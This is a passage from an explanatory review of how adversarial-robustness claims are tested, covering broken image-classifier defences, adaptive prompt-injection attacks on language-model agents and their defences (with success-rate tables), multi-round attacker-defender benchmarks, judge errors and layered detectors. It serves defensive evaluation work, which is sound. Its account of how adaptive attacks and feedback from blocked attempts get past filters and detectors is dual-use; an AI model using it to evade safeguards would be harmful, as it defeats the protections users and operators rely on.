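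One of the six defences randomly resized each image and added a random border. It had kept 32.8% accuracy against its inventors' strongest attack, but Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0%. Another defence used input transformations, such as compressing the image or rebuilding it from patches of clean images, and its accuracy fell from over 60% to 0%. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, fell from 50% to 0%. Its inventors had reported 80% accuracy when they combined it with adversarial training, but the new attack reduced this to 30%.

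A defence counted as "completely" broken may still have kept some accuracy. PixelDefend kept 9%, and LID, a detection method, kept 5%. Listing LID among the broken defences is a little unfair to its inventors, who had argued that it was hard to evade but had not proposed it as a defence.

Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the nearest one that a generative model can produce, was only partly broken. The attack succeeded 45% of the time, leaving 55% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues showed that a perfect version of Defense-GAN would have failed completely, because the generative model can itself produce digits that fool the classifier. The real version finds the nearest digit only approximately, and its errors make some attacks fail. The remaining 55% accuracy was therefore partly an unintended result of this approximation, and a better attack might have removed it.

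Over the next two years, researchers became much better at testing their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues put the share tested with adaptive attacks at close to zero in 2017, one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still reduced the accuracy of all thirteen defences they chose, using no new techniques and consistently simpler attacks than the inventors had tried. The inventors' usual mistake was to reuse an attack made for an earlier defence. A reader of a review therefore can't conclude that a defence works just because the original paper says it was "evaluated against adaptive attacks".

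Tramèr and colleagues wanted to find out whether the original tests were adequate, and did not try to reduce every defence's accuracy to zero. Most of the thirteen defences added nothing over a baseline model, but a few may have kept some benefit. They also write that some versions of these techniques may well improve robustness, but that this claim needs support from a strong adaptive test.

The nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested do extra computation on each input as it arrives. Some clean the image through repeated small adjustments, and others adjust the classifier itself. One defence took 518 times as long as the classifier it was protecting. The reported robust accuracy was too high for all nine, by between just under 5 and more than 52 percentage points.

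Croce and colleagues also measured each defence's underlying classifier on its own. One defence fell from a reported accuracy of 52.65% to 43.8%, while its classifier alone scored 49.3%, so the defence was making the classifier worse. Four of the nine defences had this effect. A fifth kept 66.6%, the highest figure in the study, but its classifier scored the same without it.

The defence with the largest real gain was a purifier by Yoon and colleagues, which cleans the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. Under attack, the classifier's accuracy was 0% alone and 33.7% with the purifier. That is less than half the 69.71% originally reported, and well below what the better classifiers in the study achieved without a purifier. The purifier also multiplied the running time by 176. Still, it did improve accuracy, so it would be misleading to call it "broken" in the same sense as a defence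 that fell to zero.

### Language models

Zhan and colleagues studied agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a payment service. In their tests, a prompt injection succeeded if the agent carried out the planted instruction. The eight defences included detectors, warnings in the prompt, paraphrasing outside text and further training the model. They tested all eight on an agent built on Vicuna-7B and six on an agent built on Llama3-8B, which already kept outside text separate from the rest of the conversation.

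With no defence, the ordinary attacks succeeded 56% of the time on the first agent and 9% on the second. Most of the defences lowered the 56% rate, and the additional training cut it to 12%. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every defence on both agents. One detector, which had flagged 61% of the ordinary attacks, flagged 1% of the adaptive ones on the first agent and 10% on the second.

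The 9% is for ordinary attacks and the figure above 50% is for adaptive ones, so comparing them doesn't show that the defences made the second agent more vulnerable. The tests also used only 100 cases, so a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The attacker had full access to two small, openly available models and to the defences around them, whereas someone attacking a commercial agent would normally have less access.

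Nasr and colleagues relied mostly on attacks that need less access. In one, a language model proposes an attack, sees how the defended system responds and tries again. They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Their main chart compares each defence's result under a weaker attack with its result under an automated adaptive one. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, gives the pairs in words:

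| Defence | How it works | Weaker attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks off parts of the prompt so that the model can tell them apart | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt found by optimisation | 0% | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model to resist jailbreaks | 8% | 100% |
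| StruQ | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist prompt injection | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Flags suspicious text with a separate classifier | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Flags suspicious text with a separate classifier | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Flags suspicious text with a separate classifier | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text with a proprietary Google system | 0% | 90% |
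| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the text | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 0% | 89% |

Seven of the twelve adaptive figures are above 90% and two are exactly 90%. The "weaker attack" column does not always show what a defence's inventors reported. Many of the defences protect agents, and for most of those Nasr and colleagues ran the weaker attack themselves, using a stock template from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks. MetaSecAlign's inventors, for instance, had reported 2% on AgentDojo, but the chart has 5%. For Model Armor, the chart has 0%, but the detailed results give 28% for the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This discrepancy affects how much worse Model Armor appears to do under the adaptive attack, but doesn't change its adaptive figure.

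The detailed results also include the same attack on models with no defence, so readers can see how much protection each defence added. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the adaptive attack succeeded 100% of the time with no defence and 99% with Spotlighting. PIGuard reduced this to 71%, but the agent also completed fewer of its ordinary tasks, down from 74% to 39%.

The results were different for GPT-5 Mini, where the attack succeeded 75% of the time with no defence, 47% with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard. The search stopped after 800 tries per scenario, and Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would produce high success rates here too. They did not test this, but it is a reasonable expectation, and the contest gives it some support. In the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one contestant succeeded in every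 one.

### What survived

Adversarial training is the clearest survivor. The version that Athalye and colleagues tested, by Madry and colleagues, chooses the network's parameters θ to solve

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the change to the image and J is the cost from the panda example. The inner maximum represents the attacker, who looks for the change that makes the network most wrong. The outer minimum represents training, which adjusts the network to do as well as possible against that attacker. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the developers approximate it with projected gradient descent.

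On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, this network still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues were unable to lower its claimed robustness, but the claim was only that it would label about half of the images correctly.

The other claim that held in 2018 was for cascade adversarial training, a related method that needs less computation and adds attacks made against one network to the training data of a second. Its inventors reported 16% accuracy at a budget of 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Madry and colleagues' network keeps more than 70% at the same budget. The claim for cascade adversarial training survived because its inventors had tested the method with a strong attack and reported a low figure. A reader who records only "survived" or "broken" would rank it above Defense-GAN, although the two were tested on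 different data and neither label shows how much protection a defence gives.

Later figures for adversarially trained networks are higher. One such network, used inside a defence that Croce and colleagues tested, kept 53.9% accuracy at nearly the same budget, and the best of the fixed classifiers in their study kept 66.6%. These figures are from 2022 and, like all results from attacks, are upper bounds on accuracy under attack. The changes have been small compared with those for defences built on hidden gradients, whose accuracy could drop from 50% to zero in a single paper. The 2018 claim for adversarially trained networks survived, and later versions of these networks improved on it.

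The protection has limits that a review ought to mention. It applies to changes within the budget used in training, and a network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks gains little protection against changes measured in other ways. Athalye and colleagues also noted that researchers had found it difficult to apply this training to ImageNet, which has larger images and many more classes.

The success of adversarial training on images does not show that a language model is robust because its developers trained it on attacks. Zhan and colleagues use the name "adversarial finetuning" for training a model on a stored collection of attacks that it had resisted. Nasr and colleagues, discussing Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, argue that training on fixed or weak attacks fails for language models as it did for image classifiers. They say that only training that searches for new attacks as it goes has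 brought meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for. The failures of these defences are therefore not evidence against adversarial training in the strict sense.

The researchers left out some of the most promising defences. Athalye and colleagues excluded two defences with mathematical proofs. Nasr and colleagues excluded agents that decide which actions to take before they read any untrusted text. A planted instruction can't change a plan that has already been made, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios. The serious drawback of these agents is that many tasks can't be planned in advance. If a user asks an agent to read an email and do what it asks, the agent can't know what to do until it has read the email. But for the tasks they can handle, these agents may well be more robust than any of the twelve defences in the table.

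### What thirteen failures in thirteen can show

It is tempting to turn this record into a general rule that defences do not work. The result of Tramèr and colleagues looks like the best basis for one, since all thirteen defences failed. Suppose the thirteen were a random sample from a large population of published defences, and that a share s of that population would survive an attack of the same quality. The probability that all thirteen fail is then

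(1 − s)¹³

If a share s of defences survives, the probability that all thirteen in a random sample fail is (1 − s)^13, which falls to 5% when s = 1 − 0.05^(1/13), or about 0.21. So even with a perfect random sample, thirteen failures in thirteen would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with about one defence in five surviving. That conclusion is weaker than "nothing works", and for several reasons it is less reliable than the arithmetic suggests.

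Tramèr and colleagues chose papers accepted at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, and took only one defence when two shared an idea or seemed likely to fail in the same way. This non-random selection suited their purpose of teaching others how to attack defences, but it gives little evidence of how common each type of defence is. If most published defences were variations on a single weak idea, this sample would include only one of them, whereas a random sample would include many.

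The direction of the bias is hard to work out. Papers at leading conferences may be better than average, in which case the survival rate among all published defences would be lower. But leaving out defences with proofs, or agents that plan in advance, makes failure look more common than it is. Researchers also tend to publish successful attacks and forget about unsuccessful ones, which has the same effect. Tramèr and colleagues guarded against this last problem in their own study by reporting every defence they initially selected.

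The calculation also assumes that the thirteen results are independent. In practice, some of the defences turned out to fail in similar ways, and the same team attacked all of them. If the thirteen carried only as much information as six independent tests, the upper bound would rise from 21% to 39%. (The number six is only an illustration, since nobody knows the right one.)

Adding the six studies together does not solve this, because some of the 61 defences they list are the same. Zhan and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues both tested a detector from the company Protect AI and the method of repeating the user's request. Carlini is also an author of four of the six papers, so the six are not separate samples of what attackers in general can do. That is no reason to doubt the attacks, which others can check by running them. The total also mixes defences for image classifiers from 2018 with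 defences for language-model agents from 2025, and there is no reason to expect the two groups to have the same survival rate. Neither the total nor any single study provides a base rate for a review of malware detectors.

Then there is the matter of what counts as survival. The nine defences that Croce and colleagues tested give three different answers:

- None of the nine kept its reported accuracy.
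- Four did better than the classifier inside them.
- Five kept a robust accuracy above 40%.

No defence both improved on its own classifier and kept high accuracy. The four that improved on their classifiers had accuracies of only 3.7% to 33.7%, because those classifiers were weak to begin with. The five that kept high accuracy did so because of the classifiers inside them. The survival rate is therefore four ninths if survival means improving on the classifier, five ninths if it means keeping high accuracy, and zero if it means both. A single label for each defence would hide the reason for this difference.

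The record does support a narrower conclusion about published figures. When outsiders have seriously tried to break a defence, they have usually found that its inventors overestimated its robustness, even after inventors began running adaptive tests themselves. A reader who finds no re-evaluation of a defence therefore has good reason to treat its published figure as optimistic. However, the overestimates vary too much for a standard correction. In the study by Croce and colleagues alone, a reported 65.70% fell to 61.0% for one defence and a reported 65.07% fell to 12.6% for another, and a reader could not have told from the original figures which would fall further.

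## Recognising a test that was too weak

A defence paper often contains signs that its robustness figure is too high, and a reader can find many of them without running any code. The paper should describe the attack, and it may include results that a working attack could not have produced.

### Faults in attacks on classifiers

Most attacks on classifiers, like projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjust an image to raise an objective, such as the cost J from the panda example. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) traces the common faults to particular stages of this process.

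The best-known fault is gradient masking, in which the defence hides the gradient that the attack program needs. Athalye and colleagues describe three ways a defence's design can cause this. A step such as rounding pixel values has no usable gradient, a random step gives a different gradient each time, and a long chain of computations can make the gradient extremely small or extremely large.

Masking can also come from the scale of a classifier's scores, as Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The usual objective is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y. Its gradient is

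−(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i ∇ₓ z_i

where the z's are the raw scores from which the classifier computes its probabilities. If the classifier is almost certain of the correct label, then 1 − p_y and all the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the whole gradient.

Suppose the correct one of two labels leads by 5 points. The wrong label then has a probability of about 0.7%, which is enough to give a gradient. If the developers multiply every score by 100, the lead becomes 500 and the probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks records as zero. The classifier still labels every image as before, but the attack program no longer has a gradient to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published classifier, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make the measurement much more accurate.

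Two reviews gave readers opposite impressions of defensive distillation, which has the same weakness. The classifier kept 95% accuracy when Pintor and colleagues repeated the original test, but only 1% when they attacked the raw scores instead of the probabilities.

Randomised defences need a different correction. If a defence shifts and resizes each image at random, the gradient for one draw gives a change that fools the classifier under that draw but may fail under the next. A proper test averages the gradient over many draws. Carlini and colleagues also recommend running the attack with the randomness fixed at a single draw. If the attack still fails, randomness can't be the reason, and the attack itself is probably faulty.

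Sometimes an attack raises its objective without getting any closer to success. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes a test in which the attack pushed each image away from the classifier's predicted label, when it should have used the correct label. For some images that the classifier had already got wrong, the attack corrected the mistake. Detectors can cause a similar problem, because an attack that tries only to avoid the correct label may move the image into the "suspicious" category and get stuck there.

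An attack run for too few steps stops before it has made much progress. Pintor and colleagues mention published tests that used only 7 and 10 steps. The 10-step test was of an ensemble defence, whose accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when they ran the same kind of attack for 100 steps. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on common image datasets generally converge within 1,000 steps, though one defence required a million. But a large number of steps does not guarantee a strong attack. Croce and Hein found that projected gradient descent with a fixed step size soon levels off, often at a poor result.

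Researchers may also attack only one component of a system. One defence compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its inventors could not compute a gradient through the compression, so they attacked the classifier alone and then tried the altered images on the full system. Most failed, and in Pintor and colleagues' reconstruction the system kept 74% accuracy. An attack that took the compression into account reduced accuracy to 1%. This fault is particularly relevant to combined defences, because each added component is another that a test can leave out.

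Finally, the attack program may contain a bug. Pintor and colleagues found that four widely used software libraries returned the last image their attack had tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. Researchers would then have recorded a successful attack as a failure.

### Signs in the results

Several useful checks follow from one piece of logic. If attacker B can do everything attacker A can and more, the best attack available to B must do at least as well as the best available to A. In symbols, if S_A and S_B are the sets of attacks open to each,

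S_A ⊆ S_B implies robust accuracy against S_B ≤ robust accuracy against S_A

When a results table shows the opposite, the test of B did not use B's best attack, so the robustness figure from that test is too high.

**A one-step attack beats a many-step attack.** A many-step attack should never do worse, because it could take the same first step and stop. If a paper reports that the defended model is 40% accurate under a one-step attack and 55% accurate under a hundred-step attack, the longer attack has probably become stuck, and the defence may be masking the model's gradient.

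**A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** An attacker with full access to the model can always run the black-box attack, so a white-box attack should do at least as well. If using gradients makes the attack worse, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues advise checking this image by image, because a white-box attack can succeed more often overall and still fail on images that the black-box attack breaks. Random search is a cruder check. If it finds successful changes to an image that the gradient attack missed, the gradient attack was too weak.

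**Accuracy stays above zero when the allowed change is unlimited.** With no limit, every attack should succeed, because the attacker can swap the earlier panda photograph for one of a gibbon. Even an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, lets the attacker turn every image the same plain grey, so that no classifier can do better than guess. Accuracy well above guessing at that limit shows that the attack is failing to find changes that must exist.

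**More effort makes no difference.** Effort can mean a larger budget or more steps. The attack's success rate should rise with the budget, so a flat curve well short of 100% suggests that the attack is stuck. With more steps, the success rate should rise and then level off. If doubling the steps still breaks more images, the researchers stopped too early. If it doesn't, there may be no more images to break, or the attack may be stuck, and the other signs can help to tell which.

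These signs show that an attack has a fault, but not how much the fault matters. Pintor and colleagues ran two versions of projected gradient descent on six published robust classifiers, using ten images for each and setting no limit on how much the attack could change an image. Both versions failed on at least two of the ten images for every classifier, and on all ten for one classifier. Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. These failures are a good reason to test the classifiers again, but an attack that gets stuck with no limit may still do fairly well when only small changes are allowed.

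A test that shows none of these signs may still have been weak. Carlini and colleagues say that completely ineffective defences could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest defences do not satisfy them all.

### Testing the attack

A more direct approach is to check whether the attack works before trusting its failures. Pintor and colleagues propose six automatic indicators, which flag problems such as a missing gradient, an unfinished search, or a success that the program found and then discarded. The indicators flagged nothing in two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network (0% accuracy under attack) and the other of an adversarially trained network (48%). For seven defences whose original tests had known flaws, the indicators identified faults that the researchers could then correct. Pintor and colleagues also applied them to attacks on one Windows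 and one Android malware detector, so the method is not limited to images.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* describes a test that plants a known weakness in the defended network. The researchers replace only the network's final layer, which turns its internal measurements into a label. For each test image, they generate random variations, some well inside the attacker's budget and some exactly at its edge. They train the new layer to give one label to the original image and the inner variations, and another label to the variations at the edge. If the layer separates the two groups perfectly, at least one permitted change to the image must alter its label. The researchers then run the defence paper's own attack on the modified network and count how often it finds such a change.

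If an attack misses a weakness planted in a network, its failure to find one in the original network is little evidence that none exists. To pass the researchers' test, an attack had to find the planted weakness 95% of the time, and the original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed. One found it only 4% of the time. Its code had let part of the network change during the attack, and after the researchers fixed this and allowed more steps, the defence's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

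Defences with a detector need an additional test. If the detector does not flag the planted weakness, an attack can easily find it without accounting for the detector. The researchers therefore also reverse the task, so that the attack must find an altered image that the detector does flag. The original attack on one defence scored 26% on the ordinary test and 63% on the reversed one because it targeted only the classifier. A new attack on both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

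Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, since two flawed evaluations passed it. One pushed images away from the wrong label, which the test could not catch because the modified network starts with every label correct. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Four of the later attacks that broke defences failed the test, so even they may have missed some weaknesses.

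### What AutoAttack adds

AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein designed to run without adjustment by the user. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that start with large steps and halve the step size when progress slows. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that does not use gradients, so gradient masking cannot interfere with it in the same way.

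One of the gradient attacks uses cross-entropy, and the other uses an objective designed to avoid the scaling problem:

−(z_y − highest score for any other label) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 multiplies both the top and the bottom of the fraction by 100, so the objective does not change.

Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but two, and by more than 10% for 13 of them. A reader can therefore treat a paper that relies on a weaker test with some suspicion. But they present AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim it is the best possible attack.

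Pintor and colleagues' results show why it is only a minimum. They compared AutoAttack's two gradient methods with an attack corrected for each of seven defences. Each figure is the robust accuracy on 100 images.

| Defence | Original attack | Better of the two AutoAttack methods | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 0% | 1% |
| Network that keeps only its strongest internal signals | 67% | 28% | 9% |
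| Random changes to each image | 32% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse models | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on how an image responds to attack | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 1% |
| Extra "rejected" category | 75% | 2% | 3% |

For four defences, the better standard method did about as well as the corrected attack. For the other three, it left 12% to 51% accuracy, compared with 0% to 9% under the corrected attack. The full AutoAttack suite might have done better, since Pintor and colleagues used only half of it. Those three defences involved randomness, erratic gradients or a step with no gradient, so a reader should be especially cautious when a defence has one of these features and the paper reports only AutoAttack.

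AutoAttack automatically warns of some of these cases by comparing black-box with white-box results. According to *RobustBench* (2020), the warning appears when Square Attack, which is black-box, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2% beyond what the white-box gradient attacks achieve. The check works only if the black-box attack is good enough to expose the problem.

A new detector that catches 99% of AutoAttack's altered images has not achieved much, because AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all of these images at the usual budget of 8/255, and that other existing attacks do better against a simple defence. The paper presents this as evidence that the benchmark is unrealistic.

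### Fixed prompts, few tries and single turns

The gradient checks are less useful for language-model tests, because many of the attacks are ordinary text, written without computing a gradient. The strength of a test still depends on how hard the attacker searched. The simplest tests run a stored set of prompts once and count the successes. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), of the security company Lakera, write in *Gandalf the Red* that model providers already block many of the attacks in public collections, which makes the results too optimistic.

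Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, took 62 sequences of inputs that had each succeeded against one of three models and replayed them against all three. The sequences succeeded in 67% of trials against the original model, but in only 12% against the other two. If a developer tests a new model with attacks collected against older ones, a low success rate may therefore reflect poor transfer rather than a strong defence. Even against the original model, a third of the replays failed, so a single failed run does not show that an attack has stopped working.

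The stored attacks came from a benchmark that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026. In each of its 21 scenarios, one language model (the defender) does a job such as sorting support tickets or reviewing conference papers. A second model (the attacker) controls part of the text the defender reads and tries to make it break a rule. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier replies, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, for a total of 945 contests.

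| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

These are attack success rates from the revised paper. The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives slightly higher figures after 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. In both versions, a study that scored only the first round would have found almost no weakness in any of the three models. The overall rate was still rising when the contests ended, so 11.4% is not an upper limit.

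The choice of attacker also made a large difference. Across all three defenders, Opus succeeded in 16.8% of its contests as the attacker, Gemini in 12.1% and GPT-5.4 in 5.4%. A low success rate can therefore mean that the attacking model attacked poorly or, as Jain and colleagues point out, that it refused to write some attacks.

In the earlier example, a 5% chance of success per try became about 92% over 50 tries. That calculation assumes that tries are independent and that every goal is equally hard. If attacks instead succeed on every try for 5% of goals and never for the rest, the success rate is 5% after one try and still 5% after 50. So even when tries are independent, an average success rate of 5% per try can mean anything from 5% to about 92% over 50 tries, depending on how the successes are spread across goals.

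An attacker who learns from failed tries can succeed more often than one whose tries are independent. In the benchmark, the overall first-round rate of 0.3% would give about 4.7% after 15 independent tries, less than half of the 11.4% that Jain and colleagues measured. They also tested this directly on three scenarios. Attackers who could see their earlier tries and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who also had 15 tries but no history succeeded in none. The test was small, but the difference is too large to plausibly be chance. A paper that reports "15 tries per goal" should therefore also explain what the attacker learned between tries.

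Longer conversations do not always favour the attacker. In another test on three scenarios, an attacker with the same instructions throughout won 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round, but only 31% when the defender remembered the conversation. A defender with a memory may notice that someone keeps asking for the same thing. But real attackers can often open a new session, so a study that tests only one continuous conversation may miss a more effective attack, just as a single-turn study may miss one that needs several messages.

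### Judges that make mistakes

Pfister and colleagues note that it is difficult to tell whether an attack succeeded, and that many evaluations instead measure whether a defence detects malicious intent. A defence can do well on that measure by stopping obvious attempts that would have failed anyway, while letting subtle attacks through. In their own online game, players try to extract a password from a chatbot, and an attack counts as successful only if the player obtains the password.

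Most harmful requests have no such clear answer, and researchers often use another language model as the judge. If t is the true success rate, a the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and b the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the measured rate is

m = a·t + b·(1 − t)

Suppose a judge recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes. If 2% of attacks actually succeed, the measured rate is 6.7%, and nearly three-quarters of the recorded successes are mistakes. If 50% succeed, the measured rate is 47.5%, which is close enough for most purposes. A judge that is adequate for testing a weak defence can therefore be nearly useless for testing a strong one.

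More tries per goal make a false success more likely. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of failed tries as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it will record at least one false success for about 40% of goals after 50 failed tries. Missed successes instead make a defence look safer than it is. Researchers can estimate both kinds of error by having people check a sample of the judge's decisions, including some recorded failures.

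Even when a program applies a fixed rule, the result can depend on which rule it applies. Jain and colleagues used a program to check each reply for specific violations, such as a forbidden code in a drafted email, and counted 108 successes in 945 contests. A broader rule that searched the whole reply for protected information raised the count to 152. It also changed the ranking, because the success rate against Opus rose from 7.9% to 15.2%, while the rate against GPT-5.4 rose only from 9.5% to 10.8%. Some of the additional cases were replies that repeated text the attacker had supplied, which breaks the rule but may reveal nothing new. The original count may also have been too high, because one scenario, about approving vulnerable code, counted approval as a success even when the attacker had submitted a repaired version. Removing possible cases of this kind left 97 successes. Each of these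 rules is defensible, so a reader needs to know which one a study used.

### One name for several success rates

"Attack success rate" can mean different things even when everyone agrees on what counts as a success. Suppose 100 people each send 20 prompts to a chatbot, pursuing ten forbidden goals between them. Of the 2,000 prompts, 60 succeed. The successes come from 40 different people and cover nine of the ten goals. The success rate is 3% per prompt, 40% per attacker and 90% per goal.

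An operator who wants to know how much harmful material gets out may care about the rate per prompt, while someone guarding a single secret needs to know whether any attacker gets it. Pfister and colleagues propose an attacker failure rate, the share of attackers who never succeed during a session. It equals one minus the usual success rate only when each attacker has a single try. In the example it is 60%, much lower than the 97% block rate for the same events.

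The way crashes are counted can also affect the results. Jain and colleagues also ran an open competition in which teams built their own defences around one model, and some of the defending programs crashed. In the original records, attack success rates against the best and worst defences differed by 44.7 percentage points, but the gap was 26.5 points after the researchers excluded contests with crashes. Counting a crash as a win for the attacker may be fair if the defence has to stay online, but a crash is little evidence of whether the defence can recognise an attack.

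### Questions to put to a study

- Did the attack target the whole system, including every filter, detector and random step?
- How many steps or tries did the attacker have, and was the success rate still rising when the researchers stopped?
- Did a one-step, black-box or random attack break anything that the main attack missed?
- What happened when the researchers removed the limit on the change?
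- Did the attack find a weakness that the researchers knew was there?
- If the researchers used only a standard suite, does the defence have a feature that the suite handles badly?
- Could the attacker see the system's replies and use them to plan the next try?
- What counts as one success, and is the rate per try, per goal or per attacker?
- Who or what judged the results, and how often did people checking a sample disagree?

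## Testing whether combined defences in classifiers fail together

The usual argument for combining defences is that their miss rates multiply. Suppose three detectors each miss 20% of attacks, and the system blocks whatever any of them flags. If their misses are independent, only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of attacks get past all three, so the system stops 99.2% of attacks even though each detector stops only 80%.

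This works only if the misses are independent. The system misses 20% of attacks if all three detectors miss the same ones, which makes two of the detectors useless, and it misses none if every attack is caught by at least one detector. Separate miss rates of 20% are compatible with any joint rate in that range, so only a test of the whole system can show the actual rate.

### What separate miss rates leave out

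A fairly small shared weakness can make the combined miss rate much higher than the product of the individual rates. Suppose 10 of every 100 attacks exploit a flaw that all three detectors have, and each detector also misses 10 of the other 90, independently of the rest. Each detector still misses 20%. The system misses the 10 shared attacks plus 90 × (1/9)³, or about 0.1, of the others, so its miss rate is 10.1%. This is nearly thirteen times the 0.8% expected if all the detectors' misses were independent. A fourth detector with the same flaw would lower the system's miss rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

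Combining detectors also raises the false positive rate. If each detector independently flags 5% of harmless inputs, the three together flag 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. A company that scans 10,000 harmless files a day would get about 1,430 false alarms, compared with 500 from a single detector.

The operator can reduce this number by making each detector less sensitive. To keep the system's false positive rate at 5%, each detector may wrongly flag only about 1.7% of harmless inputs, and a detector tuned that way also catches fewer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues found this problem in a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's scores change. One version used a single source of noise. Another used ten, so each of its checks had to be more lenient to keep the false positive rate the same. Against their first attack, the version with one source detected 17%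 of the altered images, and the version with ten detected 10%. A better attack reduced detection to zero.

### Why independence on stored attacks says little

Researchers can run a stored collection of attacks through several detectors and record which attacks each one misses. If the misses look independent, they have learned how often an attack drawn from that collection gets past the whole system. An adaptive attacker does not draw attacks from a collection. Let Aᵢ be the set of permitted changes to an input that both fool the classifier and get past detector i. The attacker succeeds if

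A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ A₃ ≠ ∅

which means that at least one change is in all three sets. For the defence to hold on that input, the overlap has to be empty, and a small overlap is not good enough.

Suppose a million changes to an image would fool the classifier, and three detectors each miss 20% of them independently. About 8,000 changes would still get past all three detectors, and the attacker needs only one. Bringing the expected number below one would take nine such detectors, and if each had an independent false positive rate of 5%, together they would wrongly flag 37% of harmless inputs. A real image also has far more than a million possible changes.

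The overlap isn't necessarily hard to find either. An attacker who knows the detectors can write a single objective that covers all of them and follow its gradient, instead of trying changes at random. So the useful measurement is how much harder it is to beat all the components together than to beat the best one alone.

### What the attacker learns from being blocked

An attacker without access to the components has to learn from the system's responses. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models this for layered computer security in general. Suppose a system has n layers, and each try has a probability p of getting past any one of them. If the attacker learns which layer blocked the try, and a layer stays beaten once it has been beaten, the average number of failed tries before the attacker is through all the layers is

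n(1 − p) / p

For two layers and p = 0.02, this is 98. If the attacker learns nothing and must pass both layers again on every try, each try succeeds with probability 0.02², or one in 2,500, and the average number of failures is 2,499. The gap grows quickly with the number of layers. With five layers, the average is 245 failures for an attacker who learns and more than 312 million for one who learns nothing.

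A system that tells users which filter rejected their input may therefore lose most of the benefit of having several. The model is simplified, and 98 could be too low because a change that gets an image past one detector may stop working when the attacker alters the image again to get past the next. It could also be much too high for an attacker who has the components and can compute gradients, since a gradient contains far more information than a refusal.

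Lohn is fairly optimistic about layers because each failed attempt gives the defender a chance to catch the attacker. If the defender notices 5% of failures, Lohn's formula gives the attacker a 0.95⁹⁸, or 0.7%, chance of getting through two layers unnoticed. This figure is too low because the formula uses the average number of failures, and some attackers succeed early. Allowing for them raises the chance to about 8.4%. The benefit also depends on someone watching for repeated failures and shutting the attacker out, which is impossible if the attacker has a private copy of the system to practise on.

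### Three combinations tested in 2017

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether combining several weak defences produces a strong one. They attacked two defences whose parts were meant to complement each other, and a third they assembled from unrelated detectors. The attacker knew everything about the model and the defence.

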